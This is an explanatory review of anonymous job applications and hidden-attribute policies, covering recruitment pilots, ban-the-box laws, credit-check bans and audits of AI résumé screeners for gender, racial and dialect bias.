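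Forms also change what recruiters pay attention to. Having the type of education the advertisement asked for raised an applicant's chance of an interview by 9 percentage points in Gunnared and by about 20 in the anonymous districts. Åslund and Nordström Skans suggest that formal qualifications count for more when recruiters can't read a personal letter. This may be fairer to people who write awkward letters, but it is worse for someone who needs a letter to explain an unusual career.

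Another drawback of anonymous application forms is the extra work for applicants. The anonymous openings in Gothenburg attracted 23 applicants on average, compared with 45 in Gunnared, perhaps because people who weren't very interested didn't bother with the form. Still, 48% of the German applicants who used a form and answered a survey preferred anonymous applications, while 31% preferred ordinary ones. *More Than Bias Reduction?* (2026) found that potential applicants liked anonymized résumés best, standard forms second, and ordinary résumés least.

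### Blind orchestra auditions

The best-known study of blind selection is about musicians. Many American orchestras began to put a screen between the player and the jury at auditions. In *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse used differences in screen use to study how screens affected women. According to Bøg and Kranendonk's summary, they found that a screen raised a woman's chance of advancing by 50%.

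This figure comes from comparing how the same musicians did in auditions with and without a screen. In a simpler comparison of success rates, women did not generally do better behind a screen. Goldin and Rouse attribute this to less skilled women auditioning when there was a screen, an explanation Åslund and Nordström Skans also mention. That is a reasonable argument for following individuals, but few musicians auditioned both ways.

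Goldin and Rouse's study is weak evidence that screens helped women. In 2019 the statistician Andrew Gelman and the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen criticized it for its noisy estimates. The 50% figure applies only to certain preliminary rounds, and in semifinals the estimated effect of a screen on women was negative. Goldin and Rouse had acknowledged the large standard errors and the contrary result, but popular accounts usually omitted both.

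Even a solid result from screened auditions would not easily apply to anonymous applications, because a jury behind a screen still hears the candidate do the job, while a recruiter has only a description of past work. That description may be harder to interpret without knowing whose it is.

### Compulsory and voluntary schemes

The French trial did not show whether compulsory anonymity would help minority applicants more than a voluntary scheme. In Nijmegen, Gothenburg and Helsinki, recruiting managers were not supposed to be able to opt out. The estimated effect on interviews for minority applicants was positive in all three cities, though only Gothenburg's was significant at the 5% level. This fits the view that the French result came from relying on volunteers. But these employers were city governments that had chosen to address unequal hiring, and most private firms may respond differently.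 Their recruiters also invited minority applicants much less often than majority applicants when they could see names, whereas the gap among the French volunteers was small. Compulsion may matter mainly because it brings in employers with larger gaps.

After Helsinki made anonymous recruitment voluntary in 2021, managers used it in only about 1.6% of recruitments. The managers who used it were younger than the others, more likely to speak Finnish as their native language and less likely to be women. These characteristics had not predicted anonymization during the pilot. Kanninen and colleagues can't say whether the managers who opted in were more or less prejudiced than the rest. Either way, a voluntary scheme used this rarely can't do much for minority applicants in the city as a whole.

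Managers who see no discrimination have little reason to volunteer. Radboud University reports that in the Hague study, only 7% of managers believed that a migration background strongly influences an applicant's chances, compared with at least 37% of applicants and 42% of the public.

Krause and colleagues nevertheless oppose a nationwide requirement. They argue that it would achieve little in large firms and skilled occupations, where discrimination appears to be lower, and nothing where almost every applicant gets an interview. They would consider it for particular sectors or jobs, and they think firms should want to hire without discrimination out of self-interest. The self-interest argument is weak if managers don't believe they discriminate. But a requirement doesn't guarantee compliance either, as Helsinki's unverified openings show.

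The table compares the five main pilots, with effects in percentage points.

| Setting | Assignment | Who chose to take part | What was hidden | Effect on interviews | Effect on hires or offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2010–2011 | None; past or parallel recruitment served as the comparison | Eight organizations | Name, contact details, gender, nationality, age, birthplace, disability, marital status, photograph, job dates | Mixed, and dependent on the control group | Not studied |
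| Nijmegen, 2006–2007 | Officials assigned seven departments | The city; departments had no choice | Name, email address, birthplace, country of origin, nationality | Majority's lead about 6 smaller, not significant | No clear effect on the gap |
| The Hague, from 2016 | None; before and after | The city | At first, name, email address, birthplace, nationality, photograph and some language skills; later also standard forms | Majority's advantage fell from 2–3 times to 1–1.5 times | Minority gain significant in 2016 only |
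| Gothenburg, 2004–2006 | Two volunteer districts and one comparison district | District personnel offices, not recruiting managers | Everything except education, experience, current job and other relevant details | About +8 for women and for non-Western applicants | +6.5 for women, none detected for non-Western applicants |
| Helsinki, 2020 | City chose 13 job titles after abandoning randomization | The city; managers had no formal choice | Name, address, age, language skills, school names, job dates | +4.9 for foreign-named applicants, significant at 10% | +7.2 by first name, +2.6 to +4.6 by other measures |

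## When employers guess at what has been hidden: criminal records

Many American job application forms ask whether the applicant has ever been convicted of a crime, with boxes to tick for yes and no. "Ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask this at the start of the hiring process. Employers can still check later, after the first interview in New Jersey and after a conditional job offer in New York City. Hawaii introduced the first such law in 1998, and by 2021, 37 states and 150 cities and counties had them, though many covered only government jobs.

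These laws hide an applicant's criminal record but leave the name on the form. A criminal record is not a protected attribute, but it is correlated with race, since an estimated 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else. Supporters therefore expected the laws to help Black men in particular. But an employer who wants to avoid people with criminal records can use race to guess who has one, which is a form of statistical discrimination. Black applicants without a record then lose the chance to show that they don't have one. In anonymized recruitment, a recruiter might use a diploma to guess an applicant's ethnic origin, whereas here the employer uses race to guess whether the applicant has a record.

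### Applications before and after the laws

Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, tested this by sending nearly 15,000 fictitious online applications for entry-level jobs, mostly at chain restaurants and shops. They sent them before and after ban-the-box laws took effect in New Jersey and New York City in 2015. The applications went out in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. All the applicants were men of about 21 or 22, and a random half had a minor felony conviction, which they disclosed if the form asked.

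For a comparison group, Agan and Starr used employers whose forms had never asked about convictions, so the laws didn't change what those employers saw. If $G$ is the white callback rate minus the Black one, their estimate of the law's effect is

$$(G_{\text{after}} - G_{\text{before}})_{\text{asked}} - (G_{\text{after}} - G_{\text{before}})_{\text{never asked}}.$$

Anything that changes the racial gap equally at both kinds of employer cancels out.

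At employers that asked applicants about criminal records until ban-the-box laws stopped them, white applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 45% more afterwards. Agan and Starr put the second figure at 43% in the published version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). The laws widened the gap in callback rates by about 4 percentage points.

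In a letter to Congress published by the National Employment Law Project (NELP, 2019), critics objected that randomizing applicants' race doesn't rule out different employment trends for Black and white workers. That is true, but comparing employers that dropped the criminal record question with employers that never asked it removes any such trend that affected both kinds of employer. The result would be wrong only if something else had widened the racial gap specifically at employers that used to ask. This is possible, because the researchers couldn't choose which forms had the question, but the critics would need to suggest what else could have widened the gap.

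Before the laws, employers that asked about criminal records called back about 13.6% of applicants without a conviction and 8.4% of those with one. We can roughly estimate who gained and lost by assuming that these employers treated Black and white applicants alike before the laws, and afterwards treated every white applicant as having no conviction. White applicants would then have a callback rate of 13.6%, and Black applicants a rate 4 points lower, at 9.6%. Black applicants without a conviction would therefore lose 4 points, while Black applicants with one would gain about 1 point and white applicants with one about 5.

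| Applicant | Callback rate before | Callback rate after |
|---|---|---|
| White, no conviction | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| White, conviction | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Black, no conviction | 13.6% | 9.6% |
| Black, conviction | 8.4% | 9.6% |

In these simplified figures, white applicants get 42% more callbacks than Black applicants after the law, close to the actual result. Black men with convictions gain a little, but Black men without them lose much more. If a quarter of real Black applicants had convictions, their average callback rate would fall from 12.3% to 9.6%.

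An employer who marks applicants down in proportion to their chance of having a conviction would have to put that chance at 77% for Black applicants to arrive at 9.6%. Using the population figures of 25% and 6% would have produced a gap of only 1 point between the fictitious applicants. In a real applicant pool with those conviction rates, each group's average callback rate would have stayed where it was before the law, while callbacks within each group would have shifted from people without convictions to people with them. Agan and Starr conclude that employers overestimated the real difference in conviction rates. That seems likely, though an employer with plenty of applicants might reject anyone whose risk looks above average, which could produce a large gap even if the employer's beliefs were accurate.

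Agan and Starr also gave some applicants a one-year employment gap, or a high-school equivalency certificate instead of a diploma. Both might suggest time in prison, but neither significantly affected callbacks. So employers seem to have relied on the name even though the form contained other clues.

### Did young Black men lose jobs?

Callbacks don't show who gets hired, and people with records who reach an interview might do well there. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, therefore studied employment. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households, to compare changes in employment between 2004 and 2014 in places with and without ban-the-box laws.

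They estimate that the laws reduced employment among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. Employment fell by 2.3 points among Hispanic men of the same age and education, a drop significant only at the 10% level, and white men were unaffected. Employment rose by 2.8 points among Black men aged 35 to 64 without a degree, who are less likely to have left prison recently. This suggests employers used age as well as race to guess at records. Employment also fell more among young Black men when national unemployment was high, which makes sense if employers turn away whole groups only when they have plenty of other applicants.

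However, most of these laws covered only government jobs, which employed about 5% of young Black men without a degree. A loss of 3.4 percentage points equals about two-thirds of those jobs, and Doleac and Hansen's estimate for the fourth year after a law, 8.4 points, exceeds the total. Most of the loss would have to come from private employers that the laws didn't cover. Doleac and Hansen point out that public campaigns encouraged private firms to drop the question too, and that Walmart and Target did so voluntarily. But national companies presumably also changed their forms in places without laws, which wouldn't create a difference between places with and without them.

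Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the list of laws and repeated the analysis. The Current Population Survey still gave a similar estimate, but the much larger American Community Survey showed no detectable effect. The two results differed significantly, and Burton and Wasser found no evidence that sample composition or survey weights explained the difference.

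Doleac and Hansen had argued against using the American Community Survey because its employment questions changed in 2008. When they used only the years from 2008 onwards, they did find a significant loss of employment for young Black men. But they ran that check before Burton and Wasser corrected the data on the laws, so it doesn't show whether the loss remains after the corrections.

Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, also used the Current Population Survey but extended the period to 2019. They reproduced the loss of 3 to 4 points for 2004 to 2014. For 2014 to 2019, when many more laws covered private employers, they found a statistically insignificant gain of 2 to 2.5 points. The results may differ because employers were short of workers in the later period and had less room to discriminate, but Kaestner and Wang think it more likely that the early result was spurious.

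The estimated drop in young Black men's employment came mainly from laws that covered only state government workers. These laws appeared to reduce employment in this group by about 10 percentage points, even though only about 2% of the sample worked in state jobs. The effect also disappeared in places with many state workers, where it should have been largest.

Kaestner and Wang ran the same analysis on disability, which a law about application forms should hardly affect. Ten of their 45 estimates were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. In one that is especially damaging to the early result, the laws for state workers appeared to raise disability among young Black men by 5.3 percentage points between 2004 and 2014, when the average rate was about 6%. The people surveyed in those places had probably changed in some way that also made them less likely to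 work.

The estimated loss of 3.4 points is therefore too fragile to measure the laws' effect. Agan and Starr's result still holds because it doesn't depend on either survey and covers employers that the laws actually affected. It shows that some employers use race to guess at criminal records when they can't ask about them, but not how many jobs applicants lose as a result.

The later studies also do not show that the laws are harmless. Kaestner and Wang estimate that extending a law to private employers lowered young Black men's employment by 1.2 percentage points over the whole period. Their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 4.7 points to a gain of 2.3. Weak enforcement may have reduced both harm and benefit. In 2016, 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area still asked about criminal records on their application forms despite a ban.

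The evidence on people with criminal records, whom the laws were meant to help, is also mixed. According to *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*, a post from CCRC, a group that studies the consequences of criminal records, the economist Terry-Ann Craigie found that the laws helped people with records get public jobs without encouraging racial stereotyping in public hiring. Kaestner and Wang put the gain in that study at 4 percentage points, or about 60%. *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) examined two policies that took effect together and found that people with records were no more likely to pass the final background check afterwards. Weiss and colleagues suggest that employers may have relied more on other criteria correlated with criminal history.

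### Bans on credit checks

Some American states have also restricted employers' use of applicants' credit reports. Supporters argued that credit checks unfairly penalized minority applicants, who have lower credit scores on average. Clifford and Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, explain how a ban could nevertheless hurt them. An employer estimates an applicant's quality by combining the score $y$ with the average quality $\mu$ of the applicant's group:

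$$\hat{q} = w\,y + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\gamma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality within the group and $\gamma$ is the amount of noise in the score. The noisier the score, the more the employer relies on the group average. Without a score, the group average is all that remains.

For example, suppose the employer hires anyone with an estimate above 50, the two groups average 55 and 45, and $w$ is one half. An applicant from the lower-scoring group who scores 60 gets an estimate of 52.5 and is hired. An applicant from the other group who scores 40 gets 47.5 and is rejected. If the employer can't see scores, the first applicant's estimate drops to 45 and the second's rises to 55, so the employer hires the second applicant instead of the first.

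Real employers can turn to other information, and Clifford and Shoag saw them do so in a set of 74 million online job advertisements. After a ban on credit checks, the share of advertisements requiring a college degree rose by about 5 percentage points in cities with low credit scores, relative to other cities, and employers there asked for about three more months of experience. Employment rose by about 2 to 3% in neighbourhoods with the lowest scores but fell in those with slightly higher scores. Black unemployment rose by about 1 percentage point relative to other groups. A ban can therefore help people with bad credit while hurting Black workers, who are more likely to have bad credit.

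Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that the bans reduced Black jobseekers' chance of finding a job by 3 percentage points. They offer a different explanation, arguing that a ban hurts the groups for whom the banned information was most precise compared with what is left. They estimate that the standard deviation of the noise in other screening tools, such as interviews, is about 60% higher for Black applicants than for white ones. If $w$ in the formula is one half for a white applicant's interview, it is only about 0.28 for a Black applicant's, so a white applicant who does 10 points better than average gets credit for 5 points, while a Black applicant who does equally well gets credit for 2.8. This puts strong Black applicants at a disadvantage even if the groups are equally good on average.

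Bartik and Nelson also found that the rate of involuntary job loss among newly hired Black workers rose by 4 percentage points. This supports their explanation, because if employers had simply become more reluctant to hire Black applicants, those they did hire should have been stronger workers on average.

Friedberg and Hynes found that credit check bans also helped some jobseekers, raising job-finding by about 28% among unemployed people who had recently had trouble paying their expenses. They found no significant change for other jobseekers but couldn't rule out harm to them. Any harm may have come partly from employers advertising fewer jobs. Cortes, Glover and Tasci (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, estimate that vacancies fell by 5.5% in the occupations covered by the bans.

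### Which signals remain

When employers lose one piece of information, they give more weight to the rest, so the effect of hiding it depends on what else they can see. If the remaining information is accurate for everyone, little may change. If the most conspicuous remaining clue is a name, and employers have exaggerated beliefs about the group it suggests, members of that group will suffer.

Adding information can have the opposite effect. Doleac and Hansen cite research by Abigail Wozniak, who found that drug testing by employers increased Black employment by 7 to 30%. Many people had expected testing to reduce it, but the tests let applicants who didn't use drugs prove it to employers who would otherwise have guessed from their race. But more information doesn't always change the balance between groups. When a national retailer introduced personality tests, on which minority applicants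 scored lower, it hired more productive workers and the racial mix of its hires stayed the same.

Hiding a protected attribute, unlike hiding a criminal record, removes the basis for this kind of guess. The French recruiters who couldn't see names couldn't easily tell whose career gaps deserved allowances, so they probably gave the gaps more weight. Employers under ban-the-box laws could see names but not convictions, so they relied more on the names. Legally, rejecting someone because of a generalization about their race is disparate treatment, even if the generalization is accurate, whereas applicants could challenge a reliance on career gaps only for its disparate impact.

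An employer could hide both the name and the criminal record. In Agan and Starr's experiment, the name was the only clue to race, so hiding it as well would have made all four kinds of applicant in the table look alike. Real applications also contain schools and addresses, which can also suggest race. And employers who ignored a one-year employment gap when they could see names might give it more weight when they couldn't, which would hurt people who spent that year caring for a parent as well as people who spent it in prison.

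## Tests of models that are not shown the attribute

Employers who can't ask about criminal records may use race as a clue instead, and a screening model can learn to use similar clues without anyone intending it. Amazon trained a résumé-screening tool on its own past hiring data, which came mostly from men. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the tool marked down terms and experiences more common among women, and that Amazon abandoned it. Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, reported that the tool penalized the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club.

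According to Reuters, Amazon's engineers made the program neutral to the terms they had found but couldn't rule out that it would use others. Recruiters had looked at the program's recommendations but hadn't relied on them alone. Amazon never published the model or its data, so outsiders can't tell how much it lowered women's scores.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminate against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't settle whether the claims are true.

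Amazon's tool could work against women only if the résumés contained clues to gender and the scores changed with those clues. Researchers test these two conditions separately.

### Recovering the attribute

In 2019, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender from several hundred thousand online biographies, then trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. The classifiers still identified many occupations correctly at different rates for men and women. According to Leininger and colleagues, a study of English résumés by Prasanna Parasurama and João Sedoc suggests that removing gendered language can reduce the information available to a screening model. Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that image models could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which human experts can't do by looking. A person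 who inspects the data may therefore miss a clue that a model can use.

Leininger and colleagues measured leakage in résumés written by language models. They took 30 real profiles from a German job-matching company. The profiles listed skills and preferences but no name, age, gender or ethnicity. They paired every profile with the same 40 invented applicants' names, ten for each combination of male or female and German or Turkish. Five language models then wrote a German résumé for each of the 1,200 pairs. Because the men's and women's names were paired with the same profiles, any systematic difference between their résumés came from how the models responded to the names.

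The researchers then anonymized the results by deleting the names and the personal data section and replacing gendered job titles with a common form, so that *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*. They trained a simple classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, to predict the gender or ethnicity of the deleted name. They tested it on résumés from profiles that were not in its training data. Random guessing would be right half the time.

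| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion parameters | 68.7% | 56.6% |

The strongest clue to gender was a choice between near-synonyms. The models tended to use *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, in women's résumés. In men's résumés, GPT-4o-mini tended to use the gendered *Fachmann*, and Gemini often used *Profi*. Few people reading a single résumé would see *Fachkraft* as a sign of gender, since Germans often choose it because it is neutral. The researchers also checked for stereotypes, such as assertive words for men and caring ones for women, and found no consistent pattern.

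This leak occurred partly because the cleaning step merged *Fachmann* with its feminine form *Fachfrau* but left the neutral *Fachkraft* separate. The classifier could therefore still use the model's choice between gendered and neutral words. Merging all three looks easy and would remove the strongest clue, though weaker ones would probably remain.

The original profiles contained nothing about gender, so the language models had added these clues. An applicant who asks a chatbot to polish a résumé may therefore make it less anonymous. Leininger and colleagues suggest leaving the name out of the prompt. Their study used only 30 profiles, and its results may not apply to résumés that people write themselves or edit heavily.

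Some résumés gave readers a strong clue to the applicant's background, even though the classifier's accuracy for ethnicity was near chance. For example, some included the phrase *Türkisch (Muttersprache)*, meaning that Turkish is the applicant's native language. Presumably too few résumés contained such phrases to raise the classifier's average accuracy.

### Why high leakage doesn't prove use

Leininger and colleagues warn that being able to recover gender from text is not direct evidence of discrimination. Their classifier used any word that helped it predict gender, including *Fachkraft*, but that word may be useless to a screening model trained to predict other labels.

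Ceccon and colleagues studied chest X-rays from which a classifier could predict a patient's sex almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. A diagnostic model trained on the same images with unaltered labels nevertheless detected disease about equally well in men and women, with a gap of 0.01 in the true positive rate. When the researchers changed all the women's positive diagnoses in the training data to negative ones, the gap rose to 0.48, even though the images, and therefore the leakage, were the same.

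This fits the formula for the surviving penalty, which is zero if the old labels contained no penalty, however strong the leakage. Similarly, in the French trial, a foreign language was a clue to an applicant's origin, but recruiters apparently made little use of it.

Even with a small gap in the true positive rate, the diagnostic model could be using sex in ways that cancel out on average. To rule that out, a researcher would have to test how individual predictions change with sex.

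### Why low leakage doesn't rule it out

Most measures of leakage average over everybody, so they can miss a feature that reveals a lot about a few people. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) demonstrates this with invented data. One feature has a value that occurs in 1% of records. At the strongest setting, 92% of the people with that value belong to a group that makes up 20% of the population. Yet the feature predicts group membership with an AUC of only 0.51, barely better than guessing, because it is almost no help with the other 99%. A flexible screening model could still treat the people with the rare value differently.

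Sharma therefore looks for a feature's most revealing value. The test flags the feature if, among people with some value, the group's share reaches

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of everyone and $B$ is how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. For a group that makes up 20% of the population, setting $B$ to 19 gives a threshold of about 83%. A fixed threshold of 95% would work badly for small groups. It would require a value to be 614 times more common inside a group that makes up 3% of the population, but only 4.75 times more common inside one that makes up 80%.

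The employer has to choose $B$, and a high value can miss proxies that matter. In the earlier example of a surviving penalty, living in the minority's postcode area has a ratio of 8 and listing the native language has a ratio of 14. If $B$ is 19, the test flags neither, but an applicant with both has a ratio of 112 and so a 97% chance of belonging to the minority. Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only single features.

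Firms often delete a feature once they decide it is a proxy, but the model loses any legitimate information the feature contained. Sharma proposes adjusting the feature instead. A second model uses a person's other features to compute a correction, which the firm adds to the proxy. This model is trained to keep corrections small while reducing the group's share among people with the feature value that most reveals membership. Training requires data on group membership, but the finished model can adjust a new applicant's feature without data on that applicant's group.

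In Californian census data, a group labelled "some other race" made up 12% of the people studied but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Removing education from a model that predicted income lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjusted version of the education feature reduced the group's largest share in any education category to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that education had added.

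However, the final model receives the adjusted feature along with the other features that determined the correction, so a sufficiently flexible model can learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original proxy. The adjusted column looks cleaner to an inspector, but all the columns together contain as much information about the group as before. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on the techniques.

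### Splitting a score gap into paths

A gap in scores between men and women could come from their qualifications, from how a model responds to their names, or from both. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) tried to separate the two causes.

They generated 60,884 fictitious résumés for nurses, teachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They drew gender, race, age, state and education from a large American population survey, so these characteristics are correlated as they are among real workers, unlike in a correspondence test. They added years of experience based on a second survey, first names typical of the person's gender and age, and surnames typical of their race.

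Four language models then scored each text résumé for its job from 0 to 100. Another four models, which can process images, scored pictures of the résumés, with and without a photograph of the applicant. Apart from the photographs, no résumé stated anyone's gender or race.

The gap between men and women illustrates the method. $S$ is an average score with three subscripts. The first is the applicants' gender, the second is the gender whose education and experience they have, and the third is the gender whose names and home states they have. So $S_{mff}$ is the average score men would get if they had women's qualifications, names and home states. The method divides the total gap, $S_{mmm} - S_{fff}$, into three parts.

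1. Change only the gender and leave everything else as it is for women. The change in the score, $S_{mff} - S_{fff}$, is the direct effect.
2. Replace women's education and experience with men's. This gives the effect through qualifications,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{mmf}-S_{mff}) + (S_{mmm}-S_{mfm})\big].$$

3. Replace women's names and states with men's. This gives the effect through proxies,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{mfm}-S_{mff}) + (S_{mmm}-S_{mmf})\big].$$

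The formulas use averages because the order of replacement can matter. If a model gives credit for a master's degree only to applicants with men's names, the formulas assign half of that credit to the degree and half to the name. The three effects add up to the total gap.

Nobody can observe applicants who are men in one respect and women in another, so Yu and colleagues estimated the mixed averages with a statistical model of the scores, adjusting for age and race. Their results for GPT-4o-mini follow, in points by which men scored above women. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

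| Occupation | Total gap | Through qualifications | Through names and states | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | +1.2 | +1.6 | −2.6 | +2.2 |
| Software developers | 0.0 | +1.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Construction labourers | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Nurses | +0.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 | +1.9 |
| Teachers | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Male and female software developers received the same average score because men's advantage in education and experience cancelled out a penalty against men of about the same size from other sources. An auditor who compared only average scores would miss both effects. In 6 of the study's 120 combinations of model, job, attribute and résumé format, a direct effect and an opposite indirect effect left no detectable total gap.

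The direct effect was statistically significant in 49 of the 80 cases without a photograph, while chance alone would produce about four. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred gender or race from the rest of the résumé and used it, so leaving the attribute out is not enough to prevent discrimination.

This conclusion goes further than the data allow. In the text résumés, gender could affect the words on the page only through the name, state, education and experience. If a model infers gender from a first name, that effect is part of the proxy path. If the calculation accounts exactly for names and qualifications, the effect along the direct path should be zero.

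A direct effect probably remains because the calculation uses coarse categories. Yu and colleagues sorted first names into typically male, typically female and neutral, and reduced seven levels of education to three. A name with 70% female bearers counts as neutral, so if a model scores such names differently from other neutral names, part of the difference can show up as a direct effect of gender. Few men have typically female names, so there is also little data for estimating how men would score with those names. That may be why some direct and proxy effects are large and opposite, such as +5.3 and −6.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's scores of accountants.

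It is safer to add the direct and proxy effects together. For GPT-4o-mini, their sum ranges from about 1.7 points in women's favour among software developers to about 0.6 points in men's favour among nurses. These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they could decide who makes a shortlist if many applicants have similar scores.

The photographs are clearer evidence that a model can use gender when it is available. The image model InternVL2-8B scored male construction labourers 0.07 points above female ones without photographs and 7.2 points above with photographs. Yu and colleagues found a noticeably larger direct effect with photographs in 8 of 20 comparisons. An image generator produced the faces, so they may also have differed in hairstyle or glasses, but an employer has little reason to include a photograph anyway.

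Deciding which path is legitimate is a separate problem. The study treats education as a qualification, but the employer in *Griggs* lost its case over a diploma requirement it couldn't show was related to the job. Yu and colleagues accept that other classifications are possible. They haven't yet tested whether their method would recover a bias of known size deliberately built into a model.

### Swapping names in front of language models

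A name swap avoids most of these estimation problems because the researcher changes one thing and observes the decision. Gao and colleagues did this with 14 language models and 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for real American entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and one distinctively white. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to call the applicant. They also compared men's and women's names for 13 of the models.

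GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and men's names by 1.9. None of the 13 newer models favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin, by up to 3.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 newer models in the gender test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either measure.

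Gao and colleagues suggest that the bias reversed because companies changed the later stages of model training. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from before 2024 and didn't vary the training. The newest model in the study dates from April 2026, and they turned off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models, so the most capable current systems may behave differently.

The average gap also understates how often the names mattered. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Roughly 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one, so most of the differences cancelled out in the average. Some may have nothing to do with race, since a model can also respond differently to two names from the same group. Comparing white names with other white names would show how much of the 15% is this kind of noise.

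Other audits differ on who benefits. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, summarizes earlier work in which models mostly favoured women. In the largest of these studies, David Rozado tested 22 models on 70 professions and found that nearly all the models favoured female candidates. But the paper also describes research by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered framing of job descriptions when it evaluated candidates.

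The wording of the advertisement can change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six models that anyone can download. Assertive wording lowered women's scores, and wording that emphasized cooperation partly reversed this. Coded language that hinted at exclusion greatly lowered non-white candidates' scores. The researchers also removed the labels stating each candidate's group and found that these labels were the main cause of the differences. Hiding the attribute should therefore help considerably in that setting.

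Results also depend on how the test is designed. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that adding realistic hiring details to a prompt could bring out biases that simpler tests missed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the audit method can affect results about as much as demographic bias does. A published audit may therefore be a poor guide for an employer unless it uses the same model with a similar prompt and similar advertisements.

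Deleting the names from the otherwise identical résumés in Gao and colleagues' experiment would end the gaps. The researchers set the models to always give their most likely answer, so two identical applications should get the same decision. Removing the names would eliminate an advantage for white applicants with GPT-3.5-turbo and one for Black applicants with Llama 3.1 8B.

### Dialect as a proxy

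Real applicants don't submit identical text, and anonymization usually leaves their wording unchanged. Leininger and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Tan and colleagues, *Small changes, big impact*, in which subtle social and cultural markers in anonymized résumés still led to unequal results from language models. Dialect is one such marker, and researchers have studied it in more detail.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to speakers of different dialects and judge their character. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy", which is translated as "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt about its writer that didn't mention race, and compared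 the probabilities that a model gave to different adjectives, jobs or verdicts. They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since people who speak differently may also write about different subjects, and got similar results.

All 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with less prestigious work. The strength of a job's association with the dialect explained about 19% of the variation in prestige across occupations. The jobs most closely tied to standard English included professor and psychologist, while those most closely tied to African American English included cook and guard. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a tweet, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the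 death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

These percentages don't predict what would happen in a real court or personnel office, where a decision would depend on more than a tweet. But the pairs had the same meaning, so the wording must have caused the difference. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text containing errors. They concluded that neither a general prejudice against dialects nor one against unusual spelling and grammar could adequately explain the results.

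When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with them were all positive, whereas those most strongly associated with the dialect were all negative. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, seems to have improved only the descriptions given when the group was named. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans was 0.22 in GPT-3, which was not trained this way, and 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which was. For speakers of the dialect it was −1.15 and −1.03, not a significant difference.

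An audit based on names or racial labels could therefore pass a model that penalizes the dialect. A model might also treat dialects equally and still respond to names.

Employers often compare applicants with each other, which may increase the effect of dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, first separately and then next to its translation. All three generally rated African American English less favourably even when rating the tweets separately. Side-by-side comparison increased the average standardized gap in DeepSeek-V3's ratings by about 52%.

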